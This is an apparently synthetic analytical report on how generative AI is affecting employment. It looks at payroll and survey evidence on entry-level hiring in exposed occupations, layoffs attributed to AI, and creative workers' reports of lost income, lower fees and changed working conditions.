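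Data by employer give only a rough idea of whether this has happened. Between May 2021 and May 2023, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded a fall in the occupation's jobs from 20,490 to 18,150 in the industry group that includes translation agencies, and a rise from 9,710 to 10,270 in schools. By 2025, however, the wider professional-services category accounted for a larger share of the occupation than in 2023, and education for a smaller one. Agencies also supply interpreters, so even a detailed count by employer would not separate them from translators.

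The wage figures leave out the self-employed altogether, so they do not reflect the lower rates that agencies pay freelancers for post-editing.

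## Payroll records and entry-level hiring in the knowledge professions

Government household surveys interview too few people to follow one age group within one occupation. The Current Population Survey, which produces the US unemployment rate, covers about 60,000 households a month, which include only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25. Payroll companies have records on far more people because they process the wages of everyone their clients employ.

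In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. Their August 2026 revision follows the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The economists ranked occupations by the 2023 exposure ratings and divided them into fifths. The two most exposed fifths include software developers, customer service representatives, bookkeepers and receptionists.

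### The gap among workers aged 22 to 25

The records show that employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, it grew by about 4 per cent. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 rose by about 10 per cent even in the two most exposed fifths.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, they would have had about 1,100 young workers in June 2026 for every 1,000 in November 2022. They had about 890, which is 19 per cent fewer. About half of the 210 missing jobs existed in 2022 and disappeared, and the other half are growth that did not happen. The same calculation with data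 to July 2025 gave a shortfall of 15 per cent, so the gap has kept widening.

Firms opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Most of those aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 had aged out of the group by June 2026, so an employer could shrink the group by hiring fewer replacements, without dismissing anyone. The rate at which young workers in the most exposed occupations left their firms fell, at least as much as it did for young workers in the least exposed occupations. Most of the people affected were therefore never hired, and they would not appear in any count of layoffs.

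Base pay has changed little. Among people who stayed at the same firm, it grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations, but this was true at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear link with exposure. However, ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses, commission and shares, which make up much of the income in some of the most exposed professions.

The type of AI use also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to separate use that automates work from use that complements it. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on the scale of automating use. This relationship weakened steadily with age. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over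 40. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the better evidence that AI is involved.

### Rival explanations

Exposed occupations are more often office jobs, require more education and are easier to do from home, among other differences. To test whether these differences explain the gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at firms with records going back to January 2018. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth, before and after adjusting for other differences between occupations.

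| Adjustment | Gap in growth since November 2022 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | 17.3 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | 8.0 |

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that young workers' troubles are the predictable result of the sharpest tightening of monetary policy in four decades. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's launch. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that, in Iscenko and Millet's data, job adverts for occupations exposed to AI began falling faster than other adverts in 2022.

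In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. Their measure of sensitivity comes from years before 2020 and doesn't distinguish young workers from older ones, so it may miss some of the effect of rates. But the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked and was still growing in 2026, so interest rates alone are a poor explanation for it.

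American employers have been hiring few people and dismissing few, which hurts beginners most because they have no job to keep. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) points to a slowdown in teenagers' summer hiring, even in sectors that AI barely affects. A general hiring slump can explain why young people overall are struggling, but it less easily explains why those in occupations exposed to AI have done worse than others of the same age, or why Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in occupations that seldom require a degree.

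Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Excluding computer occupations leaves the gap almost unchanged, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, only about one in ten young graduates works in the technology industry, so the industry's troubles could account for only part of a wider decline.

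**Remote work.** Employers may be less willing to train beginners they seldom meet in person. Using online professional profiles and job adverts, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened considerably once they allowed for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, the link with AI grew stronger and the link with remote work weakened. The two teams' data evidently differ, and neither result is conclusive.

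**Education.** Adjusting for education halves the gap to 9.1 points. With all three adjustments, the gap is 8.0 points, which could be due to chance. Pandemic school closures may have left recent graduates less prepared, in which case less of the gap is due to AI. Alternatively, AI may be replacing the formal knowledge that graduates bring to their first job, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the figures with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range. Education is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because even among occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell in the most exposed and rose in the least exposed.

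**Trends before ChatGPT.** Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, when office staff could keep working from home. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose by about 13 percentage points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, mostly by November 2022. The other 17 points took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level. Firms that had over-hired might cut too many jobs for a while, but the decline has now continued for more than three years.

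The timing of the decline is less clear when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firms, which removes the effect of a bad year at any one employer. In their February 2026 analysis, the decline became significant only in 2024 in this comparison, and they concluded that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. A delay would be consistent with AI as a cause, since few firms could have reorganised around ChatGPT within months of its release.

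These within-firm estimates have also become less certain. Earlier versions of the study led with relative declines of 13 and then 16 per cent after adjusting for changes at each firm. With job titles now better matched to occupations, the estimate is about 7 per cent for the most exposed fifth and 11 per cent for the next. When the economists include only firms that regularly hire young people, the 7 per cent decline shrinks to 5 per cent and could be due to chance. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they call their results descriptive patterns and say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

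### National data on young workers

ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared their results with the American Community Survey, the government household survey that Makridis used for artists. At ADP firms, young people's employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the national survey, the difference was 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

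The payroll data and the national survey differ much less for the knowledge professions. In professional services, information and finance, exposed jobs for young people grew more slowly than unexposed ones, by 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. The two sources differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people grew 24.5 points faster than unexposed ones in the survey but 7.4 points more slowly in the payroll data. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of this difference. The 19 per cent shortfall is therefore a poor guide to young workers in the whole economy, but a gap of about that size looks plausible in law, consulting, software and finance.

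Government records linking employers to employees give some independent support to the payroll findings. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) ranked combinations of industry and state by exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, while it held steady in less exposed industries. As in the payroll data, a drop in hiring caused most of the decline. These workers' earnings also grew slightly more slowly than those of young people in less exposed industries.

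The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the rate can recover even if firms hire fewer people, because it is measured against the number of young employees they have. If a firm with 100 young employees hires 40 a year, its hiring rate is 40 per cent. If it shrinks to 88 young employees and hires 35 a year, the rate is still about 40 per cent, although five fewer people get jobs each year.

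Tucker estimates that changes in monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in employment through mid-2025, a larger role than Brynjolfsson and colleagues' adjustment suggests. Some trends had also shifted around the start of the pandemic. The sudden drop in hiring right after ChatGPT's launch is harder to explain, because very few employers could have replaced trainees with the ChatGPT of early 2023. Some employers may have hired less because they expected to need fewer trainees, or something else may have reduced hiring at the same time.

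### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

Exposure scores show where AI could be useful, but not which employers have adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied employers' adoption in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, teachers, accountants, legal professionals, marketers and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of each person's job, hours and earnings up to December 2024.

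About 43 per cent of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, and 6 per cent banned them. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 per cent more than people who had neither used them nor been encouraged to, but the same workers had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After its launch, neither their earnings nor their hours changed relative to other workers, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day.

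None of the 11 occupations showed a significant change in earnings on its own. These included marketers and software developers, who can negotiate their own pay, and teachers, whose pay is set by central agreements. Estimates for single occupations are imprecise, though. Most users put the time they saved into other tasks, and some took on new work such as checking what the chatbots had written. However, chatbot users who changed occupation between November 2022 and December 2024 saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. There were too few of them to raise the average, and ambitious people may be more likely both to use chatbots and to change occupation.

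Young people's employment also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, including software, customer support, law and marketing. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Early-career workers made up about 8 per cent of employment, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that if every workplace encouraging chatbot use had suffered the largest loss consistent with their data, this would explain about 0.14 points of the fall, or less than a quarter.

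The American and Danish studies reach different conclusions partly because they make different comparisons. Suppose two law firms usually hire ten trainees each. Only one adopts AI, but both cut their intake to eight because they expect software to take over contract review. A comparison between the firms shows no effect, since both made the same cut. A comparison between law and nursing shows trainee hiring in law down by a fifth relative to nursing, but it would show the same fall if both firms had lost clients. The Danish design can therefore miss effects that reach a whole profession. The American design can detect them, but researchers using it can mistake other profession-wide problems for effects of AI.

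Humlum and Vestergaard think such wider effects were small, partly because 99.5 per cent of workers who had not used chatbots said that AI had not affected their earnings. But everyone in the survey had a job when the researchers chose the sample, so it left out graduates whom no firm had hired.

The studies also cover different years. The Danish records end in December 2024, but the American within-firm decline became noticeable only that year, and the simpler gap was still widening in June 2026. Employers in 2024 mostly had chatbots rather than agents that could complete a junior employee's assignment. The Danish evidence is a good reason to doubt that workplace chatbots had caused much of the early decline in hiring, but it doesn't cover 2025 and 2026.

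Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a rough check on adoption for those later years by grouping American states by how heavily their residents used Claude. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 per cent in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest use. The states also differ in their industries, so this comparison is much weaker than one between individual firms.

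### Why unemployment has stayed low

National studies of all workers have mostly found stability. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University reported on changes in the mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people in the most vulnerable occupations should fall, but they found no such decline. According to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025), the mix of occupations looked similar to the early years of the personal computer and the internet.

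Unemployment has also risen by similar amounts among the workers most and least exposed to AI. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) found that the unemployment rate had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points for the least exposed.

These results do not contradict the payroll study. Fewer than 10 per cent of workers in the ADP sample were aged 22 to 25, and about 57 per cent of that age group worked in the more exposed occupations, so the affected group was less than 6 per cent of all employees. A shortfall of 19 per cent in that group amounts to roughly 1 per cent of all jobs, and some of the people who missed out will have found other work. A change of that size could easily go unnoticed in a national average.

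Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers either. They estimate that their method could detect a rise of about one percentage point relative to unexposed workers. It would therefore detect a recession for office workers similar to that of 2007 to 2009, which would double their unemployment rate from 3 to 6 per cent, but not a modest downturn.

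Unemployment is also a poor measure of what happens to beginners. Someone looking for a first job has no previous occupation, so she cannot be assigned to an exposed one, and she may go back to university or stop looking. Massenkoff and McCrory instead measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. After ChatGPT's launch, they entered highly exposed occupations at a rate 14 per cent lower than in 2022, with no such drop for older workers. The result was barely significant, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately, but it is consistent with the payroll data. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) also reports larger falls in job-finding and job-switching among workers with high exposure to AI and high adoption of it.

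Employers may also be looking for different skills. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* links growing demand for AI skills to about 45 per cent of the decline in the share of 18- to 24-year-olds in work. That estimate uses the skills listed in job adverts, not records of firms automating tasks, so it may reflect employers moving towards specialists rather than replacing beginners with software.

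In November 2026 American unemployment was still just 4.0 per cent, but hiring had stalled and employers cut 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Graduates can struggle to find work even when unemployment is low, if people who already have jobs keep them and few new posts open.

### Layoffs attributed to AI

Companies sometimes attribute job cuts to AI. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where roughly 160 million people have jobs. Axios cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of only 17,375 in the first nine months of 2025, or fewer than 2,000 a month. The pace has probably risen, though the two firms may count differently.

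Counts of layoffs attributed to AI can be too high because companies may not give the real reason for the cuts. An executive who hired too many people in 2021, or whose sales have fallen, may find it easier to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. The Roosevelt Institute argues that predictions by AI companies' leaders have helped firms in other sectors justify layoffs.

The totals can also be too low, because they omit trainees whom firms never recruit and freelance translators whose clients stop sending work. Some companies also prefer not to mention AI, as Politano found in the media industry. If employers have responded mainly by hiring fewer people, as the payroll records suggest, layoff totals would omit most of the effect even if every company were honest about its reasons.

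In a YouGov survey that Dixon describes in The Conversation, about 3 per cent of workers reported losing a job to AI. If that held for all American workers, it would be nearly five million people, more than twenty times Goldman's count. Workers may know of losses that no company announced, including lost freelance contracts. But they can also be wrong about why they lost a job, especially when AI is constantly in the news, and careless answers can account for part of a small survey percentage. The true number could be far from either figure.

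Goldman sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than expected from past trends. By that estimate, AI investment has created more jobs than companies report cutting because of AI, but few graphic designers can move directly into construction jobs.

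### Call centres

Customer support is a useful place to look for job losses because it is highly exposed to AI, employers measure its output, and chatbots can handle some calls without a human agent. Revelio Labs (2026) reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread.

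The fall is still modest, given how much faster AI made the support agents Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied. Many call centres may have adopted such tools late or not at all, and cheaper support may have led customers to ask for more of it.

Employment has not fallen everywhere. The Philippine industry association says contact centres and related firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Companies in rich countries may still be moving some calls abroad while automating others, so a fall in one country's call centre employment does not by itself show that automation caused it.

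Revelio also followed people who left their jobs. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of those who moved to another job went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Unemployment statistics would not show these pay cuts because the workers had new jobs.

### Amodei's forecast for entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast this with Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise annual productivity growth by less than 0.07 percentage points over ten years.

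A year and a half after Amodei's forecast, unemployment is 4.0 per cent, less than half the low end of his range. Anthropic's own researchers calculate that if everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job, national unemployment would rise from 4 to 13 per cent. Reaching the middle of Amodei's range would therefore take job losses on a scale that none of the data yet suggest.

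His prediction about entry-level jobs is closer to the evidence, at least in direction. Young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen by 11 per cent at ADP's clients, and by 19 per cent relative to other occupations, though AI may have caused only part of this. The relative shortfall grew by about four percentage points between July 2025 and June 2026. At that rate, it would reach about 36 per cent, still less than half, by May 2030, when the five years end.

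A steady rate is a questionable assumption, however, because the technology has improved unevenly. Most of the rise in agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index, for example, came too late to affect payroll records that end in June 2026. Amodei's forecast has more than three years left to run. For it to come true, employers would have to start dismissing experienced staff as well as hiring fewer beginners, because a halt in entry-level hiring alone could not raise unemployment to 10 per cent quickly.

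## What creative workers report about income and working conditions

An illustrator may keep all her clients but now work to tighter deadlines or spend her days redrawing software-generated pictures. Payroll records would not show these changes, so professional associations and academics have surveyed creative workers. In the main surveys, the share who blame AI for lost work or income ranges from 12 to 58 per cent, largely because the surveys asked different questions and people chose whether to reply.

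### Six surveys of lost work and income

The Society of Authors, a British association for writers, illustrators and translators, ran one of the earliest surveys in January 2024. It approached its 12,500 members and other authors, and 787 people replied. According to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024), 26 per cent of the illustrators and 36 per cent of the translators who replied had already lost work because of generative AI. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* still gives these two percentages in its account of *Brave New World?*, a joint report that five British associations published in January 2026.

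The Association of Photographers, one of the five, surveyed its own members again that month. About 600 of the 3,000 replied, and 58 per cent of respondents said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*.

The Freelance League of Japan ran by far the largest survey, collecting 24,991 replies online in October 2025 and publishing the results in January 2026. Amber V reports in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”* that more than half the respondents were illustrators and another 15 per cent drew manga. Over the previous year, 9.3 per cent had lost between 10 and 50 per cent of their income because of AI and 2.7 per cent had lost more than half, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. The newspaper Nikkei and Japan's Freelance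 Association put a similar question to about 300 visual creators in spring 2026. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that 22 per cent had lost income to AI, 9 per cent had gained and 49 per cent had seen no change.

*Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* ("Almost half of British illustrators, including comic artists, have already lost work"; Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that 46 per cent of the 549 people who answered a 2026 survey by Britain's Association of Illustrators had lost a job because the client used AI instead. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 378 artists, mostly in North America and Europe. They found 35 of them through a convention and trusted contacts. They reached the other 343 through social media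 and asked them for evidence, such as a portfolio, that they were professionals.

| Survey | Replies | How people came to take part | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors, January 2024 | 787 | Invitation to members and other authors | Work lost to AI | 26% of illustrators, 36% of translators |
| Freelance League of Japan, October 2025 | 24,991 | Online questionnaire | At least 10% of income lost to AI in a year | 12% |
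| Carnegie Mellon, October 2025 to January 2026 | 378 | Convention, contacts and social media | Income reduced by AI | 54% |
| Association of Photographers, January 2026 | About 600 | Survey of members | Commissioned work lost to AI | 58% |
| Nikkei and Freelance Association, March to April 2026 | About 300 | Survey of visual creators | Income lost to AI in a year | 22% |
| Association of Illustrators, 2026 | 549 | Open invitation, passed on through networks | A job lost because the client used AI | 46% |

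### Why the shares differ

The British results, as reported, are not limited to a particular period. An illustrator who lost one £300 book cover to an image generator in 2023 and has been fully booked ever since would count among the 46 per cent, but she would count in the Japanese surveys only if AI had lowered her income over the past year. Half of a profession could therefore have lost at least one job while a much smaller share has lost a noticeable part of its income.

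The two Japanese surveys also used different thresholds for counting losses. The League's 12 per cent combines two groups who lost at least a tenth of their income, whereas Nikkei's 22 per cent seems to include any fall. Their figures for severe losses are closer. A fifth of Nikkei's 22 per cent, or about 4 per cent of all respondents, had lost at least half their sales, compared with 2.7 per cent in the League's survey.

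People who have lost work to AI also have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. If 30 per cent of illustrators had lost work and they were twice as likely to reply as the rest, 46 per cent of the replies would report a loss, which is the association's figure. Nobody knows whether the real difference in response rates was larger or smaller. Among the photographers, four members in five did not reply. If none of those who didn't reply had lost work, about 12 per cent of the whole membership would have lost work, and if all of them had, the share would be about 92 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range.

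The invitation to the Association of Illustrators' survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, probably encouraged people with a grievance to respond. In it, the association promised to use the answers in campaigning and in talks with the government, and listed reduced fees, shorter deadlines and imitation of artists' styles before the first question. The association also asked illustrators unaffected by AI to reply, which may have reduced this bias, but they had less to gain from completing the ten-minute form.

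Jiang and colleagues told the artists they surveyed that the study was about AI's effects on the workplace, and they acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong negative views. Of their respondents, 99 per cent disliked generative AI and 85 per cent never used it for work. But *The state of the creative industry 2026* (May, 2026) reports that 86 per cent of the 882 creative professionals who answered a survey by the magazine Creative Boom did use it. Jiang and colleagues surveyed only visual artists, which may explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that the two surveys also reached people with very different attitudes.

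If worried artists were more likely to reply, the League's figure of 12 per cent would be too high, and a larger sample would not correct it. Having almost 25,000 replies reduces only the error due to chance, which would be less than half a percentage point.

Respondents also have to judge whether AI reduced their income. An illustrator may blame AI when a client's budget has shrunk, or may never learn that a regular client used an image generator instead of hiring them. More than half of the British illustrators had earned less over the past 12 months, but that figure includes falls for any reason, not only AI.

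AI can also reduce a writer's income without affecting her main work. In a survey of 258 published novelists, 39 per cent said that generative AI had already reduced their income. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* cites, for example, the loss of other work that supports their novel writing. A novelist who pays her rent by writing advertising copy could lose that income even if no reader chose an AI-written novel over hers.

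Far more creative workers fear losses from AI than report them. In the League's survey, 88.6 per cent regarded AI as a serious threat to their livelihood, about seven times as many as had lost income to it. In the Carnegie Mellon study, more artists thought AI had reduced their opportunities to earn (90 per cent) than thought it had reduced their income (54 per cent).

### Photographers who lost commissions and earned more

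The photographers who answered in January 2026 also reported that their incomes had risen by 10 per cent in a year. The average loss that members attributed to AI rose by 142 per cent, from £14,400 to £34,900, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*. Their association's press release, *Brave New World?* (2026), wrongly presents that increase as income "down by 142%", although earnings from photography can't fall by more than 100 per cent.

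A photographer can lose commissions to AI and still earn more. For example, one who used to earn £40,000 might lose £10,000 of product photography to AI and gain £14,000 of portraits and weddings. Her income would have risen by 10 per cent, and she would be right to tell the association that she had lost work to AI. Higher prices could also explain some of the reported rise in income, as could a change in who replied, because photographers who had given up the trade would probably have left the association too.

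The average loss of £34,900 is harder to verify than income because it is an estimate of what people would have earned from commissions they never received. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* gives a total loss of £104.7 million, which is £34,900 multiplied by 3,000 members. This assumes every member lost that amount, although 42 per cent of respondents did not report losing work and the membership includes students, agents and businesses.

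The reported 65 per cent fall in licensed images also looks too high. The average number per photographer fell from 10,500 to 4,800, or 54 per cent. The 65 per cent figure matches the fall in the total, from about 1.8 million images to 628,000. Dividing the totals by the averages gives about 171 photographers in 2025 and 131 in 2026, so the total seems to have fallen partly because fewer people answered the question. A drop of half would still be serious, although photographers also license fewer images when budgets shrink or clients reuse old ones.

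### What repeated surveys add

If an association runs the same survey every year, people harmed by AI are probably over-represented by a similar amount each time, so the change between years is more reliable than either year's figure. 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* gives 32 per cent as the earlier share of illustrators who had lost work to AI, so the latest result is a rise of 14 percentage points. If the two groups of respondents were comparable, about a fifth of the illustrators who had not previously lost work to AI did so between the surveys. But the association sent out its latest invitation just after a prime minister's resignation and described the moment as important for influencing the government, which may have attracted more angry respondents.

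The photographers' results are harder to interpret. 1854 Photography reports that 30 per cent had lost work by September 2024. Videomaker puts the share at 58 per cent in early 2025, though 1854 Photography describes a smaller rise, and it was 58 per cent again in January 2026. It would be strange for market changes alone to nearly double the share in five months and then leave it level for a year, so the respondents or the questions probably changed too. The average reported loss rose steeply between early 2025 and January 2026, which would make sense if the same photographers were losing more work each year, since they would already be counted in the 58 per cent.

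Surveys of music creators measure opinion more than income. In a survey of more than 2,630 members of PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, 79 per cent were worried about competition from AI-generated music, up five percentage points from August 2023 (Moore, 2026, *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music*). The rise is small, perhaps because three quarters were already worried in 2023.

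### UNESCO's forecast for 2028

In February 2026 UNESCO, the United Nations' culture agency, warned that generative AI could reduce music creators' revenue by 24 per cent and that of people in film and television by 21 per cent by 2028, according to UN News (2026). These figures are forecasts and should not be added to the survey results as money artists have already lost. Both percentages match those in a study by the consultancy PMP Strategy for CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators.

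PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) estimates how much of each market AI's output would take by 2028 and how much income human creators would lose as a result. The consultants based their estimates on market data, workshops, and interviews with about 50 people in the music, film and technology industries between July and September 2024. In music, they expected AI to account for about 20 per cent of streaming revenue and 60 per cent of the revenue of music libraries, which supply background tracks for films and advertisements. They estimated that music creators would lose €4 billion in 2028 as a result.

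The 24 per cent is the gap between creators' projected revenue in 2028 and what they would have earned that year without generative AI, not a fall from today's income. If their revenue would otherwise have grown by 5 per cent a year for five years, €100 would have become about €128. Taking away 24 per cent leaves €97, 3 per cent less than at the start. Creators would still be much worse off than without AI, but the headline might lead a musician to expect to lose a quarter of her current income.

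The forecast also assumes that copyright rules stay as they are. If AI companies had to pay for the music they train on, some of the money would come back to creators. It is also uncertain how often people who play an AI-made track would otherwise have played a human one, rather than nothing. PMP Strategy checked its assumptions with CISAC and the collecting societies, which know the market well but also want stronger copyright protection, and it does not guarantee its conclusions. The forecast could also be too low, because the interviews predate the models of 2025 and 2026.

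### Lower fees and shorter deadlines

Huxiu's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026) ("Young translators' narrow road") follows four translators in China. Interviews like these can explain how a change happens, but not how common it is. One of the translators, Pan Ting, says agencies began cutting rates in 2024, by 5 to 15 yuan per thousand characters at a time. They also stopped paying for repeated words. Many had AI produce the first draft and paid her less to correct it. She found this nearly as much work as translating from scratch, so her hourly pay fell. Anna, who runs a small translation company, used to get 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters for the best written work, but most clients now agree to only 150 to 200 or less.

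AI is not the only cause of those cuts. Foreign companies have scaled back their business in China, and large numbers of language graduates compete for the remaining work. Pan does not think AI always works well, but says clients use it as an argument for paying less.

Freelancers elsewhere also describe clients using AI to argue for lower pay. In 2023 a Japanese freelance writer in her forties took her case to a union, and Asia Business Daily's *Just Use ChatGPT* reports that clients at the time were telling writers to use ChatGPT and accept half the price. In Bangladesh, a marketing freelancer interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* said that when she asked clients why they had offered less, they answered, "I can do this with AI, too." This argument can lower a freelancer's pay even if the client is wrong about AI, as long as she believes the client might do without her.

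Some clients may also value work less once they know it was made partly with AI. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) cites research in which people paid workers less for using AI, even when the quality was the same, because they thought the work had taken less effort.

In the Carnegie Mellon survey, 33 per cent of artists said clients or employers now expected work sooner, while 65 per cent had noticed no change. Japanese creators who had lost income often reported shorter deadlines together with lower fees and demands that they use AI. Official data show no clear relative fall in the earnings of the artists most exposed to AI, but Makridis's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* suggests that creative work may take up more time before pay adjusts.

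### Clients who require AI and clients who forbid it

In ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026), which drew 573 replies in Britain, 35 per cent of copywriters said that a client, colleague or employer obliged them to use AI, nearly double the share a year earlier. In January 2024, the Society of Authors found that only 8 per cent of translators and 5 per cent of illustrators had used AI because a publisher or other client asked them to. Copywriters work mainly for businesses, so some of the difference comes from the kind of client.

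Visual artists receive more mixed messages about AI. In the Carnegie Mellon study, about a third said their bosses or clients encouraged its use, a third said they discouraged it, and a third said they did neither. Encouragement came mostly from employers who expected staff to work faster. One artist's former boss had warned that employees who wanted a future at the company must embrace AI, although every department that tried it had reported that it did some things worse. The artists whose clients discouraged AI were mostly freelancers, and these clients worried about copyright, quality and their own reputation. One illustrator dealt with publishers who strictly forbade AI and advertisers who increasingly used it.

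An artist who uses AI for a client who objects to it can lose future work as well as that job. A scientific illustrator in the study said that "being caught with AI art is a death sentence" in any serious field, because art directors would blacklist the artist. Artists who don't use AI also have to guard against being accused of it. One now records most of their work in progress as proof. In Nikkei's survey, 24 per cent of creators reported that clients had asked them to prove that they had not used AI. Documenting the work takes time, and the artists did not mention being paid for it.

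### Checking in place of making

Some clients now start a job with AI and hire a person to finish it. More than 60 per cent of the British illustrators had received a brief or mood board (a collage that sets the style of a project) made with generative AI. Clients had hired 36 per cent of them to copy AI-generated art. Comic artists reported losing work to AI and also earning money by redrawing or refining its pictures. A web developer in Bangladesh said clients often build 60 to 70 per cent of a software project with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior person to complete it.

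Rajpal argues that this shift from producing to checking will gradually deskill freelancers. Salaried staff can learn from colleagues and training courses, but freelancers build their skills mainly through paid jobs. A copywriter who spends her week removing mistakes from AI drafts gets less practice at writing. Clients also tend to treat checking as work almost anyone can do, so they pay less for it, even though it can take an expert to spot a mistake in fluent text. If AI later makes fewer mistakes, the checking work disappears too, and the copywriter will have spent years on it without becoming a better writer.

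That argument is a prediction, and nobody has yet measured freelancers' skills before and after such a change. It probably applies more to some tasks than others. An illustrator who redraws an AI picture by hand still practises drawing, though she no longer decides what it contains. The customer-support agents in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study kept some of what they had learned from AI when the tool failed, but they dealt with customers throughout and had an employer to train them.

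Beginners may never develop professional skills in the first place. Tianyi, another of the Chinese translators, learned interpreting when newcomers could still get work at small forums, campus lectures and factory visits. Clients now want interpreters with five or ten years' experience for important meetings, and many smaller meetings use AI subtitles. Without the smaller jobs, new interpreters can't get the experience clients want. Tianyi now works mainly in another field.

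### Using a tool they expect to replace them

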